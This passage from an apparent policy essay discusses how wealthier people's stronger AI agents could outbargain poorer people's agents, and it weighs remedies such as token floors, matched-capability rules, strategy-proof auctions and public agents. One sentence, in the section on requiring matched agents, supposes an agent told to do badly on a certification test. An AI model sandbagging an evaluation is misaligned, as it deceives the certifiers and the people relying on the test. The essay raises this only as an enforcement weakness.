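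For tasks with a ceiling, the lag matters only for a while. In Mozilla's comparison, which is based on Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, both kinds of model manage tasks of under eight hours and neither manages tasks of over twelve. The model a person has makes a difference only for the tasks in between. As models improve, that range moves up, and success at the tasks below it no longer depends on money.

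In a contest, a lead in capability always matters. Suppose the 1.74 ratio carried over to effort in a Tullock contest with *r* = 1, where each side's chance of winning is proportional to its effort. The side with the better agent would win 64% of the time. If free agents were a full year behind instead of 4.4 months, it would win 82% of the time. If the lag stayed at 4.4 months but capability doubled only every two years, it would win 53% of the time. So a slowdown would help people with weaker agents even if they never caught up. These percentages only illustrate how the lag and the speed of progress combine, because nobody has shown that an agent that can handle longer tasks wins lawsuits in the same proportion.

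The gap might also close if open models improve faster than closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If open and closed models both kept improving at their current rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch AI found that their lag grew from about three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026.

### The race for speed in stock trading

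In stock trading, technology became much faster, but the reward for being first remained. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so when news makes a posted price out of date, the first trader to respond can buy or sell at the old price, and slightly slower traders get nothing. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied such opportunities in two investments that track the same US share index. Because traders became faster, the typical opportunity lasted only 7 thousandths of a second in 2011, down from 97 in 2005, but the typical profit from each one hardly changed.

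*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses London Stock Exchange records from 2015 that include failed attempts to trade, and so show who lost each race as well as who won. A typical share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses, so the fastest firms were mostly racing one another.

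The average race was worth only about half the smallest step by which a share price can move, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races across the world's stock markets were worth about $5 billion a year. They put the cost to investors at roughly 0.5 basis points, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. A few firms can evidently dominate a contest at the expense of people who would never notice the loss.

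But leases and insurance claims differ from these races. A trader who comes second gets nothing, while the weaker agent in Liang and Xu's GPT-5 pairings kept more than a third of the surplus. Speed wins trading races because of how exchanges process orders, and batch auctions, which handle orders in groups, would remove most of that advantage. The six firms are also specialized companies with specialized equipment, so their success doesn't show that personal wealth buys a lasting lead. The London data cover only about two months, too short to show whether the same firms stay ahead for years.

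### When better returns buy better agents

A gap could also keep growing if wealthy people buy better agents, those agents earn them more money, and they spend some of it on even better agents. Sharp and colleagues mention this possibility as the Matthew effect, in which early advantages compound.

A simple model shows what it would take. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let *R* be the ratio of a rich person's wealth to a poorer person's. Each year, the logarithm of *R* changes by

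(*ab* − *m*) × ln *R*.

Here *a* is how strongly wealth buys capability. If *a* is 0.5, a person with ten times the wealth has agents √10, or about 3.2, times as capable. How strongly capability raises returns is *b*. If *b* is 0.04, agents 3.2 times as capable make the richer person's wealth grow about 4.6 percentage points a year faster. Taxes, competition and the spread of good agents pull the two people's wealth back together, and *m* is the strength of that pull. Starting from a ratio of 10, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.04, the model gives these ratios:

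| | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.01 | 13 | 19 | 44 |
| *m* = 0.02 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *m* = 0.03 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The gap grows if *ab* is larger than *m* and shrinks if it is smaller, so modest changes in these values can reverse the result. If cheap agents became nearly as good as expensive ones and *a* fell to 0.25, an *m* of 0.01 would be enough to hold the ratio at 10.

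Nobody has measured these numbers for AI agents. At present *a* is probably small, since most rich households don't seem to pay for AI at all. For many rich people, 0.04 looks high for *b*. If the landlord's forty flats are worth $250,000 each, the extra $48,000 his agent wins is only about 0.5% of their value a year. The tenant loses a much larger share of her wealth. If she has $10,000 in savings and would have saved the $1,200 she loses each year, the loss is 12%. In that case the ratio of his wealth to hers grows mostly because she can't save that money. The value of *b* would be larger if agents made rich people much better investors, which none of the negotiation experiments tested.

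In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless something intervenes. They think he was probably wrong about the past but could be right about the future. Until now, machines have needed workers, so as owners accumulated more machines, each additional machine earned less and wages rose. If AI and robots could do all the work, owners could keep adding machines without running short of workers, and nearly all income would go to the owners. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow very large unless governments tax capital heavily and progressively, ideally in coordination.

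Their argument doesn't depend on personal agents. In the model, *m* would fall, because most people without wealth begin to save from their wages. High returns alone wouldn't widen the gap between two owners, since a ratio of 10 stays at 10 if both fortunes double. The richer owner must also earn a higher return or spend a smaller share. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, found in Norwegian tax records that richer people earned higher returns well before AI agents existed. Better agents could increase that difference, or reduce it if everyone's agent gave good investment advice.

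In *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel that people will create new jobs for one another if they still care about what other people make and do. Poorer people would then still earn wages and could save from them. But those jobs might not pay enough for them to keep up with the owners of the machines.

In *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism* (2015), Acemoglu and Robinson argued against Piketty that no general law sets the course of inequality, because political and economic institutions shape how technology develops and who gains from it. Their criticism applies here too. If they were right, *m* isn't a fixed number. Voters could raise it by taxing large fortunes. A rich minority whose agents helped it organize could lower it by getting those taxes repealed, and the gap would then last partly because of the repeal.

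## Ways to weaken the link between wealth and agent power

A city that wanted to protect a tenant whose landlord has a more capable agent could give her a better one or stop the landlord from using his best one. It could also change how people rent flats so that a capable agent gives less of an advantage, or decide some questions by a vote in which the landlord has one vote like everyone else. Researchers and policy writers have proposed versions of each. These measures are hardest to make work where only relative capability counts, because if the tenant gets a better agent for free, the landlord can buy one that is better still.

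### Raising the floor

A floor is a guaranteed minimum of agent access or quality for everyone. Sharp and colleagues discuss a version called universal basic agency. It treats access to agents as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever they want from life. Justice would therefore entitle every citizen to it. People would need agents good enough to make a real difference and the ability to use them, not just the right to open an account. Others could still have more or better agents. Sharp and colleagues leave open how good the minimum should be, and whether a government should offer its own agent or subsidize private ones. They warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition.

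In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) proposes a federal "Token Floor" for every American. Congress would create an AI Access Fund, the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and each person could spend a monthly allocation with any certified provider. He imagines Maria, a taqueria owner in Texas whose landlord's lawyer has used AI to draft an eviction notice, while her free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges. Frazier suggests funding the Token Floor with a charge on the revenue of large AI companies, or with money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and broadband access.

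The Universal Service Fund could cover only a small part of the cost of a standard plan for everyone. Giving each of about 340 million Americans $20 a month, the price of such a plan, would cost about $82 billion a year, though bulk discounts and unused allocations would reduce the bill. The fund spends roughly $8 billion a year, which would provide about $2 per person per month if nothing were left for broadband. At the average price that Ramp's business customers paid in September, $2 buys about three million tokens. That is plenty for checking a lease, but would pay for only an eighth of the $16 project on Fable.

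An equal token allowance for everyone would narrow the gap between rich and poor, even though the rich would get it too. If a landlord spends $200 a month on tokens and his tenant spends $20, giving each of them another $20 a month would cut the landlord's lead from tenfold to 5.5-fold. But the landlord could restore his tenfold lead by raising his own spending to $380, and with forty leases to negotiate he may find that worthwhile. If the allowance is a fixed number of tokens, it stays the same size while falling prices let the landlord buy more every year. An allowance fixed in dollars avoids this because it also buys more as prices fall.

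Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested "universal basic compute", in which every citizen would get a monthly slice of a future model, GPT-7. Frazier objects that this would give one private company too much control. Altman also said in 2024 that people could resell their slice or give it away. People short of money, such as a tenant behind on her rent, might then sell their compute to the highest bidder, which would leave the gap in agent capability as wide as before.

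In his Cosmos Institute essay, Krier compares a basic agent to a public defender, the lawyer the state provides to defendants who can't afford one. He also suggests vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, that people could spend with competing providers. The vouchers would be generous for democratic decisions, healthcare and education, but not for disputes over parking or lawn ornaments. Because someone would have to decide what counts as essential, he also considers giving people a basic allocation of compute to spend as they like, with extra support for legal and democratic purposes. If agents become as cheap as he expects, this would cost little for tasks where a better agent stops helping beyond some point, but where agents compete with each other, the government would have to keep upgrading the basic agent.

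Still, a floor can help without making everyone equal. In the earlier contest between 10 people with strong agents and 90 with weak ones, tripling the majority's capability cut the minority's chance of winning from 53% to 27%.

An agent provided free of charge also has to work in its user's interest. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish "agent advocates", which serve only their users, from "platform agents", which serve the companies that control them. They think small firms could build advocates on open-weight models, but they don't want users to depend on the goodwill of Meta, Google or the Chinese government. They therefore call for publicly funded models and affordable compute. If people can spend a voucher only on platform agents, those agents might mostly recommend expensive products to them.

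Websites can make even a loyal agent useless by blocking it. Pattison and colleagues write that US websites have almost unlimited discretion to block agents through technical barriers, terms of service and a law against computer fraud. They see a preliminary ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity as a sign of an emerging standard under which an agent needs the website's permission as well as the user's. They propose that people who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent in their place, and that websites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available. This proposal would cost taxpayers little and should help the tenant more than the landlord, who can pay for a data feed or have an employee click through the pages.

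### How good free lawyers have to be

Free lawyers are the closest existing equivalent to free AI agents. Philadelphia randomly assigned public defenders to one in five murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer, and court-appointed private lawyers to the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this random assignment to compare the two. The public defenders' clients had a 19% lower murder conviction rate, were 62% less likely to get a life sentence, and had a 24% shorter expected time in prison.

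The study shows that two free services can look alike and still have very different results. It doesn't measure what a rich defendant gains by paying for a lawyer, because neither kind of lawyer charged the defendant. Anderson and Heaton interviewed judges and lawyers, who described institutional reasons why appointed lawyers were less likely to prepare their cases as thoroughly as public defenders did. For an AI agent, preparation mostly takes inference compute and access to records, which companies ration on free plans. A government could therefore promise everyone an agent and still leave people badly represented if those agents had too little of either.

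The study also suggests that raising the minimum quality of representation can help even when people face an opponent. Both groups of defendants faced prosecutors, and better lawyers changed the results without anyone restricting the prosecution. But a prosecutor's office can't hire more staff each time it faces a public defender, whereas a landlord who starts losing to tenants with free AI agents can upgrade his own agent the same day.

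Frazier and Krier both favor using public money to pay competing private providers. That is closer to Philadelphia's appointed lawyers than to its public defenders, who did better. The comparison isn't quite fair to vouchers, because a tenant with a voucher could switch providers, while the defendants didn't choose their lawyers and bad lawyers didn't lose clients to good ones. However, competition improves quality only if customers notice it, and Project Deal showed that people often can't tell when their agent has done badly.

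Frazier also cites a finding that immigrants with a representative are 35 percentage points less likely to be deported. Part of that difference may come from lawyers choosing stronger cases, which Philadelphia's lottery prevented. Frazier also cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time. A cheap agent may therefore know the law very well, but Philadelphia's appointed lawyers were qualified too, and their clients still did worse.

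### Limiting mismatches

Alternatively, a rule could stop the landlord's much stronger agent from bargaining with the tenant's. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents carry credentials stating their core capabilities, the tools they can use and who is accountable for them. Agents would deal with each other through clearinghouses, independent services that check credentials, watch for fraud and collusion, and give people some recourse when an agent misbehaves. A user could then tell her agent to deal only with agents of the same capability level, which Kapoor and colleagues think might reduce the risk of an arms race.

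Requiring both sides to use agents of the same class addresses relative capability directly, which a floor does not. If every landlord had to use an agent in the tenant's class, a landlord would gain nothing by buying a better one. Running the clearinghouses would cost money, probably covered by fees, as with card payments. The larger drawback is that people would give up some benefits of strong agents, such as finding the two-year lease that made both sides better off.

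A serious weakness of the voluntary version is that a tenant who refuses to deal with a stronger agent may lose the flat to someone who will, while the landlord can wait for the next applicant. The people best able to insist on an even match are those with good alternatives, who need it least. A listings site could solve this by requiring matched agents for everyone, or by supplying both sides with the same model.

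A required match would still be hard to enforce. The landlord could have his best agent write every message and a certified weaker one send it. He could also tell an agent to do badly on the certification test. Even if nobody cheats, the test might measure the wrong thing, since two models with similar general scores can negotiate very differently. Matching the models would also leave the landlord with his data on recent leases and his ability to wait.

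Disclosing an agent's quality would be cheaper and would prevent fewer useful deals. A tenant who learns that she faces a top-tier agent could set a firm maximum, ask a tenants' union for advice or look elsewhere. Disclosure helps only if she has options like these, because it doesn't improve her own agent.

A government might also cap the number of agents a person can run. Sharp and colleagues object that caps could hold back innovation, and that taking compute from large users could deprive big projects that benefit society. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators who act early know too little, and by the time they know enough, the technology may be too entrenched to change. A cap would also have to define what counts as one agent, since a single program might hold forty conversations or start a thousand subagents. And a landlord with a separate company for each building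 could claim an allowance for each company.

Caps should work better where someone controls who can take part. A city council that asks residents about limiting rents could accept one submission from each verified resident, however many agents helped write it. A landlord's submission might still be more persuasive than a tenant's, but he couldn't send more than one.

### Rules that leave less room for skill

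How much a better agent helps depends partly on the rules. If tenants submit sealed bids for a flat and the winner pays her own bid, each tenant wants to bid just enough to win, and an agent with data on her rivals will be better at guessing that amount. In a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A tenant can then do no better than bid what the flat is worth to her, whatever her rivals bid.

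To see why, suppose it is worth $1,600 a month to her. The table shows her monthly gain:

| Highest rival bid | She bids $1,450 | She bids $1,600 | She bids $1,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $1,500 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| $1,700 | $0 | $0 | −$100 |

In a second-price auction for a flat, a renter's bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding below what the flat is worth to her can only lose her a flat she would have been glad to rent, and bidding above it can only make her pay more than the flat is worth to her. This is true whatever her rivals do, so the cleverest agent can't do better than a free one that submits her true value. Economists call a rule strategy-proof when nobody can gain by misreporting what they want.

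She still has to know what the flat is worth to her, and an agent that investigates the boiler could help with that. She also has to trust whoever runs the auction, since a landlord who saw her bid could invent a rival bid of $1,590. What people can bid also still depends on their wealth, so a richer tenant who would pay $2,000 gets the flat without any skill.

The auction also doesn't help when one tenant is negotiating with one landlord. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if neither side knows the other's limit, and it isn't certain that a deal is worth making, no rule can complete every worthwhile deal, make honesty each side's best policy and keep participation voluntary all at once without an outside subsidy. An independent body could propose a rent of $1,475 that both sides can only accept or refuse, which leaves nothing to haggle over. But if the landlord's true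 minimum is $1,500 and the tenant would pay $1,600, the landlord will refuse and they will miss a deal that would have benefited both.

Boston changed its school admissions rules partly to protect families who didn't know how to rank schools strategically. Under the old rules, each school first admitted children whose families had listed it first, and those places were final. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all prefer North school to South and South to East, each school has one place, and Cal has priority at North. Ana's family lists the schools in her true order of preference, but Cal gets North. Ben's family expects Cal to get North, so they list South first. Ben gets South even though Ana has priority there, and Ana ends up at East.

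Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, proved that honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones under these rules. Boston replaced the rules with deferred acceptance, in which every place stays provisional until the end. North first considers all three children and keeps Cal. South then considers Ana and Ben and keeps Ana because of her priority, so Ben goes to East. A family now can't do better than a truthful list, even with a consultant or a better agent. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues report that fairness to unsophisticated families was a critical argument in the city's decision.

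The change doesn't make every honest family better off. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) found that in large school systems where many children have equal priority, many honest students can prefer the old rules while many strategic students prefer the new ones. The reverse can also happen. Wealth can also affect admissions through the priorities themselves. If North school gives priority to children who live nearby, a family that can afford a house there gains an advantage regardless of how capable its agent is.

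Agents could make rules like these practical in more places. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents make more kinds of markets workable by making it easier for people to state their preferences. Few tenants would rank 200 flats by hand, but a free agent could draft the list in a minute, and an expensive agent could not exploit a strategy-proof system.

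Where speed is the problem, the remedy is to stop rewarding whoever comes first. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that stock exchanges collect orders over a short interval and process them together at a single price. If the interval is a tenth of a second, a trader who is 5 millionths of a second faster benefits only when news arrives in the last 5 millionths of a second of the interval, or about one time in 20,000. Traders then have to compete on price. A landlord who now rents to the first suitable applicant could collect applications until Friday evening, which would help tenants whose agents check the listings only once a day. The delay is a minor inconvenience for the landlord, but it may harm a tenant who needs somewhere to sleep on Thursday.

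Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, would intervene earlier, when people choose their agents. In one of their invented examples, two people bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong model or a cheap one, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens that person's position. Without intervention, both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If a platform bans the tool, the first person's payoff rises to 4.62 and the second's falls to 3.85, increasing the total by nearly 9%. If the second person is a tenant who needed the tool to keep up with her landlord, the ban increases the inequality between them even though it raises their combined payoff.

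They then used data on bargaining among 13 real models. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised the combined gain by about 11%, but only if the platform also removed one outdated Gemini model. If that model stayed available, both sides might choose it and end up worse off than with no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models, and giving vouchers when both sides complied, raised the combined gain by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original gain.

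These interventions aim to maximize the two sides' total gains, which doesn't necessarily protect the weaker side. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a platform could use the same method to narrow the gap between the two sides' gains. In their data, though, either side could choose any model, so we can infer little from the results about people who can't afford the best ones.

Giving everyone the same amount to bid with would address wealth more directly. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive an equal amount of a virtual currency for their agents to bid on shared resources such as computing power, data and priority service. The result would be fair in Dworkin's sense if no one preferred someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Meta's planned auction of compute, by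 contrast, will let people bid as much money as they have.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better or get more out of what they buy. Second-price rules wouldn't fully solve this. If the currency is useless outside the auctions, bidders have to decide how much to save for later auctions, and a more capable agent may do this better. If people can trade the currency for dollars, the rich can buy more of it. The scheme also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one.

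### Keeping money out of some decisions

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different goods should go to people for different reasons: medical care to the sick, public office to whoever wins the votes, and luxuries to whoever can pay. He was less worried about unequal wealth than about money buying everything else, which he called dominance. Keeping everyone's money equal would require continual state intervention, so he preferred to limit what money can buy. His list of things that shouldn't be for sale includes political power, criminal justice, and "desperate exchanges", which people accept only because they have no real alternative and which laws such as the minimum wage restrict.

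If these limits hold, a landlord's money could buy him a better agent for choosing a yacht, but not a better chance in court or more influence over the council. Society would look more like 1950s New Haven as Dahl described it, where different people led in different areas. A rent cap also fits the argument, because a tenant who has to move by Friday is close to making a desperate exchange, and a cap protects her whichever agent she has. Like any price limit, it can have drawbacks, such as fewer flats for rent.

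Dworkin objected in a 1983 review that people disagree about what each good means, so Walzer's method can't settle the hard cases. Legal help is an obvious hard case, since most countries forbid buying a verdict but allow people to buy a much better lawyer. Sharp and colleagues ask whether agents should meet the same standard as human experts, or a stricter one because one person can run so many of them.

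Krier draws a similar line between two kinds of negotiation. In one, the outcome depends on what people are willing to pay through their agents, which he thinks suits commercial matters such as delivery routes. In the other, everyone's agent has an equal vote regardless of wealth. His example is the character of a neighbourhood. But elsewhere in the essay he treats an ugly new building as "a simple matter of economics", with a developer paying homeowners for their consent. People who share his general view could easily disagree about which kind of negotiation a decision calls for. A developer would rather pay, while neighbours who need the money least would probably rather vote, so whoever chooses between the two has a lot of power.

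A drawback of equal votes is that they don't reflect how much people care. Krier imagines a parent whose child has asthma and whose agent asks a high price for letting diesel lorries use her street. In a vote, she has no more say than a neighbour who barely notices the fumes. But when the decision depends on payment, a poor parent may accept a low price because she needs the money.

Voting also limits the effect of unequal agents better than a floor does, because a better agent doesn't give the landlord a second vote. It can still help him decide what goes on the ballot, find allies and persuade undecided neighbours. Krier imagines agents taking part in continuous democratic decisions on people's behalf. In that system, a weak agent could misrepresent its principal every day instead of once every few years, so people would be safer casting their own votes on anything important.

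### What governments had adopted by late 2026

South Korea has gone furthest in providing everyone with a basic level of AI access. Its "AI for All" programme promises all 51 million residents a free chatbot and a public-service agent with no usage limits. On December 2, the science minister said it would launch on December 15, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). The chatbot will help people with government services such as taxation. Nam's *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026) reports that people will also be able to make reservations and payments through messaging apps, phone calls and text messages, which should help those who find apps difficult.

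South Korea's plan avoids the single provider that worries Sharp and colleagues, because three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will run the services. Stan (2026) reports in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* that the bidding terms required 50% domestic models and run through 2030. In July, Nam (2026) reported doubts about the models' efficiency and the price of so many tokens in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*.

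Unlimited use removes one advantage of paying, but a Korean landlord can still buy whichever foreign model negotiates best, and his tenant's free agent may be considerably worse. Haggard (2026) argues in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* that a government can decide to provide access, but people's gains depend on what AI does to their work and on the decisions others make about them. He thinks the country still has to build the capacity to evaluate how AI affects hiring, credit and public services. Data on the terms people get when they use the free agents would also help show whether a floor works in negotiations.

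The United States has so far done more to widen access to AI for officials than for the public. In September 2026, OpenAI and the federal government's purchasing agency announced an agreement to waive a licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halve usage charges. The offer covers federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. A housing officer could use the discounted service to answer a tenant's complaint sooner, but the offer doesn't give the tenant an agent of her own.

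A bill from the Office of Senator Sanders would address wealth rather than agents. It combines an excise tax with a sovereign wealth fund meant to give Americans a share in AI's gains. According to the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed their own funds. Such a fund could narrow the gap in what people can afford without limiting what money can buy. If it paid the tenant $1,000 a year, she could buy a $20 monthly plan and have $760 left, though with her rent due she might reasonably skip the plan.
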